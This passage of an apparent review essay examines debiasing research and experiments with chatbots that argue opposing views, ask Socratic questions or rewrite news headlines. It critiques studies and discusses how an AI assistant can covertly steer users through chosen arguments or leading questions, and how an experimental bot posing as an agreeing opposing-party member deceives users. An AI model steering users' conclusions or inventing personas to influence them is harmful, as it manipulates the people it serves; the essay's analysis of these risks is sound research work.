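Other measures assess how people judge arguments they are given. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and rate them as weaker. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments on a related tendency to rate the same information more favourably when it supports one's own political side. Liberals and conservatives showed this bias to a similar degree, so an exercise that corrected it on only one side would probably shift average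 opinion toward the other.

Asking people how open-minded they are is a poor substitute for these measures. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews 25 years of work on a questionnaire about people's willingness to consider other opinions and unwelcome evidence. People who score high do better on many reasoning problems and believe fewer conspiracy theories, but are no better at avoiding myside bias.

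The questionnaire was also biased in a way its developers had missed. Several items asked whether people should revise their "beliefs". Stanovich and Toplak suggest that religious people took the word to mean their faith, while secular people thought of something easier to give up. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. With the older wording, an assistant that weakened its users' faith might have appeared to make them more open-minded.

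### How this overlaps with complexity

Someone who starts listing arguments for the other side has usually moved toward differentiation, but she can list an argument without accepting that it has any merit. "Supporters say the buses will run faster, which is nonsense" would count as an argument for the other side but still score 1 for integrative complexity.

A list of arguments can be balanced without integration. Suppose the opponent of the charge writes that it would speed up buses, clean the air and raise money, but would also cost night cleaners part of their pay, hurt shops and push traffic into the suburbs. Her list is balanced, but it can't score above 3 for integrative complexity because she hasn't connected any of the points.

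The difference between the two counts can also shrink when people think of fewer arguments. If someone first gives five arguments against the charge and one for it, then later gives two against and one for, the difference falls from 4 to 1 even though they haven't considered anything new. Researchers should therefore report the two counts separately.

### Considering the opposite

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper reported that supporters and opponents of capital punishment both became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy for this kind of bias in two experiments with 150 participants. One examined how people interpret new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test their first impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and gave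 others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

An instruction to be fair may do little because people think they already are. *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people see the influence of existing beliefs on others' judgements more readily than on their own. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task. For example, a supporter of the charge who reads a study finding that a similar scheme cut traffic can ask whether she would have trusted it if it had found no change.

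This question is useful even when nobody knows which side is right, because the quality of a study's methods doesn't depend on what it finds. If supporters and opponents begin to judge the same methods by the same standard, that is an improvement that doesn't commit anyone to a view of the charge. However, people can reasonably be more suspicious of a result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence.

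The original problem may also be smaller than it seemed in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020), who included an exact replication of the 1979 study in their appendix, ran three large survey experiments and found no evidence that unwelcome information makes people hold their existing position more strongly. People may still judge such information unfairly, but they may not need an exercise to keep them from becoming more extreme.

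It is also unclear how considering the opposite affects people's reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) lists increased uncertainty as one suggested mechanism. People who are less certain often give less extreme answers, so an opponent of the charge might moderate her stance without understanding the other side any better.

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, in which the first information people receive pulls their later judgements toward it, and found modest effects. Among participants given a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated a supplier's costs less favourably (d = −0.33) and were less likely to want to use the supplier again (d = −0.31) than those who did not. Their ratings of its service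 did not differ significantly. The effects on cost ratings and willingness to reuse the supplier were significant only in one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction.

### Who should supply the arguments?

An assistant can ask users to think of opposing arguments or supply the arguments itself. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) compared these approaches. Participants read about a research study, then learned that the experimenters had invented it. The experimenters asked one group to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis and gave another group three such arguments to think about. A third group learned about the tendency to keep believing retracted information.

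A later paper, *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), reports that the second and third methods, supplying counterarguments and teaching people about the bias, both work better than an older technique in which people explain both hypotheses before reading the information. A change of conclusion is welcome here because the evidence for the original belief was fictional. On a contested question, an assistant that supplied the three arguments could steer users by its choice of arguments.

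Asking users to come up with the arguments avoids this, but asking for too many can backfire. The psychologists Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that asking people for ten alternatives to a known historical outcome, instead of two, could increase hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many plausible ones.

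Something similar could happen with opinions. *Social judgment and attitudes* (Schwarz, 2000) suggests that attitudes may be temporary, formed when people need them rather than retrieved from memory. If so, the feeling of running out of objections could influence the opinion a person forms. If an assistant asks a user for ten arguments against her own view, she might think of four, give up, and conclude that her view is stronger than she had thought. Asking for two seems safer, though the 2002 experiments measured judgements about past events, not political stances.

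### Training games and videos

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether one training session could reduce bias for months. In their first experiment, participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Both covered confirmation bias and two other biases. The video explained each bias, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid it. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions from limited evidence. After each of three levels, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

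The lessons on confirmation bias teach people to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. For example, if a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, they can find out whether the honey was responsible by baking it again with the other two ingredients but no honey. To test whether someone is an extravert, it helps to ask questions that an introvert would answer "yes" to.

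The researchers randomly assigned participants to the game or the video. In total, 243 people completed the training session and 196 of them took an online test eight weeks later. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, with these effect sizes compared with the test before training:

| Training | Immediately afterwards | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | d = 1.09 | d = 0.58 |
| Video | d = 0.38 | d = 0.26 |

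The game worked better than the video even though it taught people less about the biases. On a 100-point bias-recognition test, game players improved from 36 to 59 and video viewers from 35 to 69. Recognising a bias is evidently different from avoiding it. An assistant that clearly explains myside bias may help users spot it in other people's arguments without changing their own.

The training also helped with problems that the game hadn't covered. The tests included six kinds of confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. After eight weeks, the improvement was d = 0.65 on the untaught kinds and 0.24 on the taught ones. The larger improvement on the untaught kinds is odd, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group that could rule this out. Practice doesn't explain the game's advantage over the video, since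 both groups took the same tests.

Interactive practice isn't always much better than a good explanation. In a second experiment with three different biases, the game's advantage over the video was smaller. Twelve weeks after training, overall bias had fallen by d = 1.16 among game players and d = 1.07 among video viewers.

Both experiments measured whether people gave biased answers to problems. Most of these answers could be judged by defensible standards of logic or evidence, so a changed answer was usually an improvement. Neither experiment measured political stances or integrative complexity.

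### Does the training transfer?

People often fail to apply what they have learned to new problems. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent as other academics when they face similar moral dilemmas. One course in logical reasoning, described by Axt and To, worked only when it combined abstract principles with specific examples.

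Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested transfer with business students in Paris. The students played the game about the missing neighbour in a computer laboratory and worked on a business case in a separate course with different teachers. Nobody told them that the two were connected. Some happened to play the game before working on the case and others after.

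In the case, the leader of a motor racing team has to decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and looks inconclusive. A second shows the races without failures, on a different scale. Students have to compare the two graphs to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold on race day. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986.

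Among the untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. That is a relative reduction of 19%, as in the journal's current abstract. The 29% in earlier copies doesn't match these percentages. The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, though there were only 57 of them.

This is encouraging, but most of the trained students still got it wrong. Students also chose when to train, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the training itself could have caused this. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for test scores and grades, and also compared only students who had trained within a few days of the case. The training effect remained in each analysis.

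The students' written reasons also show how bias can fall without much more differentiation. Untrained students gave an average of 2.07 arguments for racing and 1.08 against, while trained students gave 1.45 and 1.23. The gap shrank from about 1.0 to 0.2, but roughly four-fifths of the change came from fewer arguments for racing. The increase in arguments against it was not significant.

Part of the change may reflect the students' decisions. They submitted their reasons together with their choice, and someone who has decided to withdraw has less reason to write about the benefits of racing. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that students may have written their reasons to justify a choice they had already made. Either way, the results don't show that trained students considered more perspectives or connected them better.

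### When there is no answer to check

The training moved students' conclusions 13.4 percentage points toward withdrawing from the race. This shift is welcome because the graphs show that racing is a mistake. If the question had been whether to introduce a congestion charge, the same net shift toward one side would have given researchers reason to suspect steering.

The training might have made students more cautious instead of better at examining evidence, although Sellier and colleagues found that the students' lower confidence did not explain the effect. A more direct test would add a second case in which the data favour racing, the riskier choice. If trained students were then more likely to race, the training would have improved their use of evidence, whereas if they withdrew again, it would have made them more cautious.

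Researchers can check a forecast that traffic will fall by 15% against what happens, but they can't use this test on the central disagreement about the congestion charge, which is how much of a night cleaner's pay is worth giving up for faster buses. If an exercise makes opponents of the charge 10 points more favourable on average, researchers can't tell from the average whether those opponents have taken a neglected benefit seriously or started to give the cleaner's loss too little weight.

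Researchers can still test consistency by randomly varying whether a study's results support or challenge each participant's view, then checking whether people judge its methods by the same standard. They can also check whether an exercise works equally well for people on both sides. Even with good results on both tests, a supporter and an opponent of the charge could still disagree because one cares more about travel times and the other about low pay.

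A balanced list of arguments isn't a good substitute for the missing answer. Where the evidence is one-sided, as on vaccines and autism, such a list would be false balance. On questions of values, people can also have good reasons for finding most of the arguments on one side. A developer who trained an assistant to bring every user's count to zero would be assuming that both sides of every issue deserve equal numbers of arguments.

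### Rewriting the news

Another approach to reducing bias is to have a language model rewrite the text instead of training the reader. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in two experiments with opinion headlines and short descriptions from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They chose ten that conservatives had found particularly untrustworthy. Each participant read some in the original and others as rewritten by OpenAI's o3-mini.

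In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder synonyms. In one headline, President Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism", and "license to discriminate" became "permission to discriminate". These changes made no significant difference to how much 176 conservatives trusted the headlines, whether they thought the headlines told the whole story, or how open they were to the writer's perspective.

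In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences to suit "a conservative communication style". The same headline now said that others "viewed" the policy as permitting discrimination. Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and they also found the headlines more complete. Among conservatives and liberals combined, openness to the writer's perspective rose by 0.19 points. Liberals did not react against the changes, and their trust also rose slightly.

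The rewriting may have changed the headlines' claims as well as their tone. Saying that a policy permits discrimination is a stronger claim than saying that some people view it that way. The model had instructions to preserve the facts and the main viewpoint, but when other conservatives compared the original and rewritten versions, they saw a change in factual claims in 38.1% of their judgements. They saw one in 24.0% even for the synonym versions. The main effects remained after Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how similar people found the meanings of each pair. Still, readers may have trusted some of the new headlines partly because those headlines made weaker claims.

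Feroz and Kunst didn't measure whether readers' beliefs changed, so the experiments can't show whether the rewriting steered their conclusions. They also point out that the same method could make people more receptive to false stories. Someone would need to check the facts first, because a more trustworthy tone doesn't make a claim more accurate.

Testing such changes on simulated readers wouldn't be enough. Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models answer as participants with the same demographics and political attitudes as the real ones. All six predicted that the synonyms would work, but the synonyms had no significant effect on people. Three also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the deeper rewriting.

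Rewriting a headline also gives readers no practice in dealing with bias. Readers who have learned to ask whether they would trust the same evidence if it pointed the other way can use that question on any article, while those who have read only softened headlines may be just as dismissive when they next see an original one. A follow-up experiment could compare the two approaches by having both groups assess the evidence in the same unedited article a few weeks later, without help.

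## Chatbots that argue the other side

A chatbot can present the case against a user's opinion and respond to the user's objections, so it gives people more practice with opposing arguments than a rewritten headline does. Several teams have tested whether such conversations make people more open to the other side. They asked participants what they thought of their opponents, how open they were to new information or how well they understood the other side. Most of the teams also measured stances, but none scored integrative complexity.

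### Opening Up Minds

In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2023) wanted to help people understand opposing views without changing their own. They tested four conversation partners in discussions of veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination.

Farag and colleagues first had participants chat with postgraduate students while believing they were talking to a bot. Software suggested arguments from Kialo, a debating website, which the students could edit or ignore, and gave them a list of polite phrases such as "I see what you mean, but...". The researchers then trained an argument bot on these conversations and let it draw on the same arguments. A similar bot used passages from Wikipedia instead, and a control bot chatted about holidays and weekends.

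Before and after the conversation, participants used seven-point scales to rate people on the other side. A vegan, for example, rated how far non-vegans have good reasons for not being vegan, and how ignorant, irrational or immoral they are. The questions come from Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues, who found in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents* (2020) that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons.

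The question about good reasons produced the clearest results:

| Conversation partner | Conversations | Rating rose | Rating fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden human | 120 | 35.8% | 11.7% | 0.35 |
| Argument bot | 150 | 24.0% | 10.7% | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia bot | 150 | 28.0% | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| Control bot | 50 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 0.08 |

Only the hidden humans did significantly better than the control bot. Farag and colleagues take the two bots' results as evidence that bots can change attitudes too, but with so few control conversations, a difference of about 0.14 points could easily be chance. On the morality question, the average change was zero for both bots and 0.12 for the control bot. That question left less room for improvement, since 30.5% of participants gave the most favourable answer before the conversation, compared with 14.7% on the question about good reasons.

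The Wikipedia bot did as well as the argument bot, even though its replies were often confused. In one conversation about vaccines, it wrote that it didn't know about COVID-19 and described shingles as the common cold. The participant, who thought vaccines were good for people, still thought better of the other side's reasons afterward. The printed excerpt contains no reason for refusing a vaccine, so it's hard to see what the participant had understood.

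Accepting that opponents have good reasons comes close to differentiation, but a participant can agree that Leave voters had good reasons without being able to name one. On vaccination, a higher rating may also be a change for the worse. The argument bot told one participant who favoured the vaccine that some people think corners "must have been cut" to produce it so quickly. If that participant then gave more credit to people who refuse the vaccine, that counted as a success on the questionnaire, whether or not the worry was well founded. The researchers warned participants that nobody had fact-checked the bots' statements.

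The experiment can't show whether anyone's conclusions changed. Farag and colleagues recorded stances only beforehand, by asking whether people were vegan, had taken the vaccine or had voted Leave, and a fifteen-minute chat couldn't change any of those facts. Some opinions probably did shift, since one participant wrote, "It has opened my eyes to the possibilities of vegan lifestyle".

### A firm bot and a receptive one

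Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, measured stances before and after the conversation. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,035 Americans, who rated their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Each participant explained the most extreme of these views, then discussed it with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

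The researchers varied how the bot argued. A firm bot gave counterarguments without hedging or acknowledging the participant's points. A receptive bot gave counterarguments but hedged, acknowledged what the participant had said and avoided flat contradiction. A third bot did the same and added active listening, mainly by ending each message with a question. The control group chatted with a bot about firefighters. The receptive bot without active listening appeared only in the first experiment, so the combined results compare the other three conditions.

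Both styles of counterarguing made stances less extreme. Compared with the firefighter chat, the effect was d = 0.28 for the firm bot and d = 0.27 for the receptive, listening one. Manner made a difference to how participants felt about people who disagreed with them:

| Outcome for the receptive, listening bot | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the firm bot |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer feelings toward opponents | d = 0.23 | d = 0.55 |
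| Better opinion of opponents' character | d = 0.31 | d = 0.31 |
| More willing to talk to an opponent | not compared | d = 0.29 |

Judging from the first row, people felt colder toward their opponents after arguing with the firm bot than after talking about firefighters. The receptive bot also raised intellectual humility (d = 0.26), which the researchers measured with statements about the issue such as "I am open to new information."

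The polite bot, which acknowledged users' points and asked questions, shifted their opinions about as much as the blunt one did. An assistant that behaves this way is therefore not necessarily just facilitating. Users may also be less likely to notice the influence, since they enjoyed the polite bot much more. Their willingness to talk to the same bot again was higher by d = 1.35.

The effect on stances was modest. Hruschka and Appel measured each answer's distance from the middle of the scale, up to a maximum of 5 points. An effect of d = 0.27 is about 0.3 points. The average distance across all groups fell by about 0.6 points, so the people who talked about firefighters must have moved toward the middle too, perhaps by 0.3 or 0.4 points. This is expected when researchers pick each person's most extreme answer and ask the question again. In the first experiment alone, stances did not differ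 significantly between the groups.

Distance from the middle measures only how moderate people's views are. It doesn't measure whether views also shifted toward one side overall, or whether people understood the other side better or had only heard what was wrong with their own.

Hruschka and Appel chose issues where they thought less extreme views would help democracy. They say that reducing polarization is not a reasonable goal when one side's position is racist, sexist or homophobic. This deals with the problem the abolitionists posed, but only because they decided in advance which issues qualified. An assistant that anyone can use on any topic would need to make that decision constantly.

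They also suggest that humility partly explains why stances became less extreme. In the second experiment, the receptive, listening bot increased humility, and people whose humility rose more also moderated their stances more. But the survey measured both after the conversation, so people may have called themselves open to new information because they had just changed their minds. The firm bot moderated stances as much while increasing humility less, so humility can't be necessary for the effect.

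During the conversation, participants who talked with the receptive, listening bot wrote more receptively than those who talked with the firm bot (d = 0.61). In the second experiment, participants then replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, and the groups no longer differed. That lack of a difference is the most relevant result for whether a chatbot can teach a lasting skill.

### Politer replies, unchanged minds

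A larger experiment also found that tone affects how people argue. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen asked people to write a social media post on a political issue and then showed them a counterargument. According to The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm*, 3,303 people in the United States and the United Kingdom took part in 2023, and GPT-4 tailored the counterarguments to their political beliefs. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* reports that a respectful tone and a willingness to compromise could double the chance of a high-quality reply.

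Replies counted as high-quality if they gave a reasoned justification without toxic language or partisan attacks. Such replies are worth having, but "I'm against the charge because it is a tax on work" would qualify and still score 1 for IC. The University of Copenhagen (2025) adds that a better tone doesn't necessarily change people's attitudes. That fits Hruschka and Appel's finding that manner made little difference to stances, although their participants had a whole conversation, while participants in this study saw a single counterargument.

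### Who argues which side

In all these experiments, users defended their own opinions. Debate teachers often have students argue for the side they reject, hoping the students will persuade themselves a little. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues compared the two approaches with 527 Americans in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026). Of the participants, 469 argued with GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone.

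The AI always took the opposite side from the one the participant had to argue. When an opponent of the congestion charge argues pro-attitudinally, for her own view, she attacks the charge and the AI defends it. If she argues counter-attitudinally instead, she defends the charge and the AI responds with objections she already believes. The two conditions therefore differ in both the arguments people make and the arguments they hear.

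The topics included postal voting and oil drilling. The bot debated to win in half of the AI conversations and looked for common ground in the other half. Participants typically spent about 16 minutes talking.

When debating an AI, people who argued for their own view moved further toward the other side than people who argued against it (d = 0.20). They also moved further than people who wrote an essay for their own view (d = 0.43). Among people arguing against their own view, having an AI opponent did not move stances any further than writing alone. The movement seems to have come mainly from hearing the AI's case. Zhu and colleagues had expected arguing the other side to reduce hostility between the parties more than arguing for one's own view, but it reduced hostility less (d = 0.21).

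Momentary empathy, participants' sense of understanding the other side's perspective during the exercise, followed the same pattern. Participants who argued with the AI reported more empathy than those who wrote essays when defending their own view (d = 0.74), but less when arguing against it (d = 0.53).

Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an eloquent chatbot keep defending their opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. Someone writing alone could build the opposing case without interruption. Earlier work gives some support for writing alone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments in which simply coming up with arguments for the other side seemed to make people more receptive to it.

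When users practice making the best case for a view they reject, it probably doesn't help for the chatbot to rebut every attempt. People arguing against their own view showed a greater reduction in hostility (d = 0.26) and more momentary empathy (d = 0.27) with a collaborative bot than with an adversarial one. But even the collaborative bot held the participant's real opinion. A bot that helped the user build the opposing case, perhaps by asking questions, might do better still.

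The comparisons with essays are imprecise because the 58 writers were divided between two tasks. Of the people assigned to argue against their own view, 17.3% didn't do it. Zhu and colleagues kept them in the analysis. This is the right way to estimate the effect of an assistant making this request, but it probably understates the effect on people who comply.

### An increase that appeared two weeks later

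Participants could return after 14 days for a second session with a new topic. Among those who had argued against their own view with the AI, general empathy, meaning a person's usual tendency to take other people's perspectives, rose between the sessions (d = 0.17) but not significantly during either one. Zhu and colleagues think people may have kept considering the arguments they had made themselves, while their memory of the AI's replies faded.

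This would support the use of counter-attitudinal exercises, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers tested several periods and both kinds of arguing without correcting for the number of tests. A third of participants did not return. The comparison with people who had written counter-attitudinal essays rested on just 10 people. Neither kind of arguing with the AI significantly changed general empathy from the start of the first session to the end of the second.

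People who had argued for their own view showed the opposite pattern. Their feelings about opponents improved immediately, but there was no improvement at the start of the second session, when they answered questions about opponents on a different issue. The improvement therefore didn't spread to a new group of opponents, but this result doesn't show whether it lasted for the original group. Their stances on three issues they hadn't discussed didn't change either.

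### Opponents who agree and allies who don't

Most people expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that broke this pattern. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose an issue, write their opinion and discuss it briefly with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the bot to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

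The baseline was a bot from the participant's own party that agreed. Compared with it, the two surprising bots reduced affective polarization, the gap in warmth between the two parties. They also reduced the distance that participants thought there was between the parties on the issue. Both measures run from 0 to 100 and averaged just under 50 beforehand:

| Bot | Gap in warmth | Perceived distance between the parties |
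|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 |

The bot from the other party worked mainly by making people warmer toward that party, while the bot from their own party worked mainly by making them cooler toward their own side. The latter counts as less polarization but is not obviously an improvement. A disagreeing bot from the other party also narrowed the gap in warmth by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues analyzed only participants who had correctly identified the bot's position.

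Participants' own stances did not become significantly more or less extreme. They revised their view of others and seem to have kept their own conclusions, which is the combination an assistant should aim for. But the stance measure may have missed some change, because participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own opinion that they had approved before the conversation, and many may have been reluctant to disagree with it. The baseline was also a conversation with a bot, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without a conversation.

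Kim and colleagues also compared the two surprising bots with the two predictable ones and found a difference in extremity of only 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.3. But each pair contains one bot that agreed and one that disagreed, so if disagreement moderated people's views, the effect would cancel out. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that stances did not change.

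The follow-up survey, taken at least four weeks later, is more informative. The stances of people who had talked to a disagreeing bot from their own party differed from the baseline group's by 0.08 points (standard error 1.09). The 90% interval, about −1.7 to 1.9, would fit within bounds of 2 points either way. For a disagreeing bot from the other party, the interval is about −1.3 to 2.3, which slightly exceeds the upper bound. Any lasting effect on how extreme people's stances were was therefore small, but the survey could have missed both parties' supporters moving in the same political direction.

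Nearly all the benefits had disappeared by then too, except that people who had met a disagreeing bot from their own party still saw that party as further from their own position.

A separate problem is that the agreeing opponent could mislead participants about the other party. After talking to it, they placed the other party 11.3 points closer to themselves on the issue. But the bot agreed because the researchers had told it to, and would have done so even if almost no one in the other party shared the participant's view. People often overestimate how extreme their opponents are, so many of the new estimates may have been more accurate, but the researchers didn't check. Outside an experiment, an assistant that invented a friendly Republican to improve a Democrat's opinion of Republicans would be deceiving its user. It could make the same point honestly by reporting what Republicans say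 in surveys.

Kim and colleagues also scored the quality of participants' messages using seven features of language, including hedges, questions, toxicity and how much people elaborated. Scores were highest when the bot belonged to the other party and disagreed, mostly because people wrote more and responded more closely to what it had written. Coders would need to score the messages for integrative complexity to tell whether people also connected the two sides.

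### Preparing to talk to a person

People can also use a chatbot to prepare for an argument with someone else. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students talked with a bot built on GPT-3.5 about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The bot opposed everything the student argued, supported everything, or gave one argument for each side, depending on the group. The students then discussed the same question with a person who was secretly working for the researchers and always began by disagreeing.

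| Bot | Changed their answer after the bot | Trust in the bot (1 to 7) | Showed agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% | 4.56 | 31% of exchanges |
| Balanced | 31% | 5.49 | 39% of exchanges |
| Supporting | 33% | 5.17 | 49% of exchanges |

Song and colleagues describe the greater movement after the opposing bot as "enhanced openness", but a student who switches sides after five minutes of one-sided argument may have been persuaded rather than become more open. Most people would call it steering if a bot that always favoured economic growth had produced the same shift. The researchers also counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, so the 59% includes both students who switched sides and students who became less certain.

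The figures are also less reliable than they appear. A third of students changed their answer even after talking to a bot that only agreed with them, which suggests that many had no settled view to begin with. According to the summary of findings, the opposing bot changed significantly more minds than either of the others, but the detailed results show a significant difference only between the opposing and balanced bots. Running the same test on the printed counts for the opposing and supporting bots gives a p-value of about .056, just short of significance.

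The more interesting result came in the next conversation, where students who had practised with a supporting bot agreed more often with a person arguing against them, while those who had faced an opposing bot agreed less often. If this holds up, a flattering assistant might make people more pleasant to argue with, and a challenging one might make them better prepared but less conciliatory. The statistical test treated 502 exchanges as independent although they came from 83 people, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Agreement is also a poor sign of integrative complexity, because simply accepting someone's view, like simply rejecting it, ends the search for a connection between the two views.

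One student trusted the opposing bot less because it came around to the student's opinion when questioned. Others who changed their minds found that the bot had switched sides too, because it had instructions to disagree with whatever they argued. An assistant that plays devil's advocate should probably announce the role and stick to one position.

### What each experiment measured

Several of these teams already have texts that IC coders could score. Participants in the studies by Hruschka and Appel and by Kim and colleagues explained their opinions before the conversation, and Zhu and colleagues have the essays. They lack a second text on the same issue, written alone after the conversation. Asking for one would add only a few minutes to the survey.

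| Study | IC or nearest substitute | Participants' own stance | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farag and colleagues | No IC; ratings of opponents' reasons, intelligence and morality | Recorded beforehand only | None |
| Hruschka and Appel | No IC; intellectual humility and receptive language | Distance from the middle, before and after | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | No IC; self-reported empathy and critical reflection | Movement toward the opposing side, before and after | Empathy and feelings about opponents, after 14 days |
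| Kim and colleagues | No IC; seven features of participants' language | Distance from the middle, before and after | Stance and views of both parties, after at least four weeks |
| Song and colleagues | No IC; agreement and disagreement in the next conversation | Agree, disagree or unsure, before and after | None |

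## Chatbots that ask questions or lay out several views

A chatbot that argues the other side supplies the reasons, so users can absorb its case without reasoning any better. A chatbot could instead ask questions and let users find the reasons, or describe several views without defending any. Both designs seem more neutral than arguing, but someone still has to choose which questions to ask and whose views to describe.

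### The case for a Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, compare three ways AI might improve people's moral decisions. In the first, the machine decides and people obey. In the second, users choose their values and the machine works out what those values imply. Lara and Deckers object that these users don't need to understand how their values lead to the advice. If the machine stopped working, they might decide no better than before. They would also have little reason to question the values they had chosen.

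Lara and Deckers prefer a third design, in which the user proposes an answer, the assistant asks about weaknesses in that answer, and the user makes the final decision. The design is modelled on Socrates, whom Plato compares to a midwife because he helps others reach their own knowledge. The assistant would check whether the facts support the user's judgement, whether the key terms are clear and whether the argument is valid. It would also describe the main ethical theories on the issue, and could warn users when hunger or lack of sleep might be affecting their judgement.

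Lara and Deckers' proposed assistant is meant to teach people to reason, so it is a boost rather than a nudge. They want it to avoid favouring any particular values or ethical theory, but two of its functions could make that difficult.

Lara and Deckers suggest that the assistant could point out when a user's view departs significantly from common sense or the law, to prompt more careful thought. The assistant would then question people with unconventional views more than people with conventional ones. In 1855, when American law protected slavery, it would have questioned abolitionists more than slaveholders. Lara and Deckers themselves use slavery to show that moral views need room to change.

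The other is the demand for consistency. Suppose a user justifies one action by appealing to everyone's happiness and another by appealing to respect for persons, whatever the consequences. The assistant would ask for a further criterion that reconciles the two. A user who found a principle explaining when each value should prevail could score a 7 for integrative complexity. But according to Tetlock's value pluralism model, people prefer the easiest way to resolve such a conflict, which is often to play down one of the values. The user's reasoning would then become more consistent but less complex.

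### How questions can lead

Teachers have long used questions to guide students to an answer. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for testing a Socratic tutor at university, quotes a definition of instructional dialogue in which a teacher "leads" a student to "certain answers or understandings". This is reasonable when the teacher knows the answer, but a chatbot that did the same on a contested issue would steer the user's conclusions.

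Consider live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. An assistant could ask an undecided user these questions:

1. What should the police do if a person wanted for a violent crime may be somewhere in a crowd?
2. How likely are officers to spot that person by eye?
3. What could happen to other people during the search?
4. What would you want the police to have tried if someone you knew got hurt?

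Or it could ask these:

1. Whose faces would the cameras scan?
2. What would happen to someone the system mistook for a wanted person?
3. Who should decide which faces go on the list?
4. How would you find out if the police began to use the cameras for something else?

Every question is open and reasonable, and none contains a false statement or an opinion. Yet the first sequence would probably make people more favourable to the cameras, and the second less favourable. Because users would supply all the arguments themselves, they might feel that they had reached the conclusion alone. Their explanations could also become more complex. Someone who answered the second set could connect mistaken matches with the lack of oversight, but this would be elaborative complexity, because none of those questions draws attention to the people the cameras might protect.

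An assistant could ask both sets in random order, but it would still have to decide which of the user's answers to follow up. It could also ask more general questions, such as "What would worry someone who disagrees with you?" *Questions* (2025) proposes a taxonomy that developers could use to systematically create questions for a "reflection machine", which would prompt people to think about a pending decision and a computer's recommendation. General questions leave less room for slant because users provide the content, but users who know little about the other side won't have much to provide.

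*AI Moral Enhancement* suggests replacing the single Socratic assistant with several, each trained in a different wisdom tradition and with its own point of view. Users could then see which tradition a question came from. But developers would have to choose the traditions, and many users might consult only the one they already agreed with.

Researchers could measure how much the questions steer people by randomly assigning users to sequences like the two above and comparing their final stances. None of the experiments below did this, although some measured stances in other ways.

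### Explanations framed as questions

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and others got the relevant information as a question. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes a statement that violent video games cause aggression, supported by the story of a player who stabbed an opponent after losing. The question version asked whether one aggressive player shows that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive.

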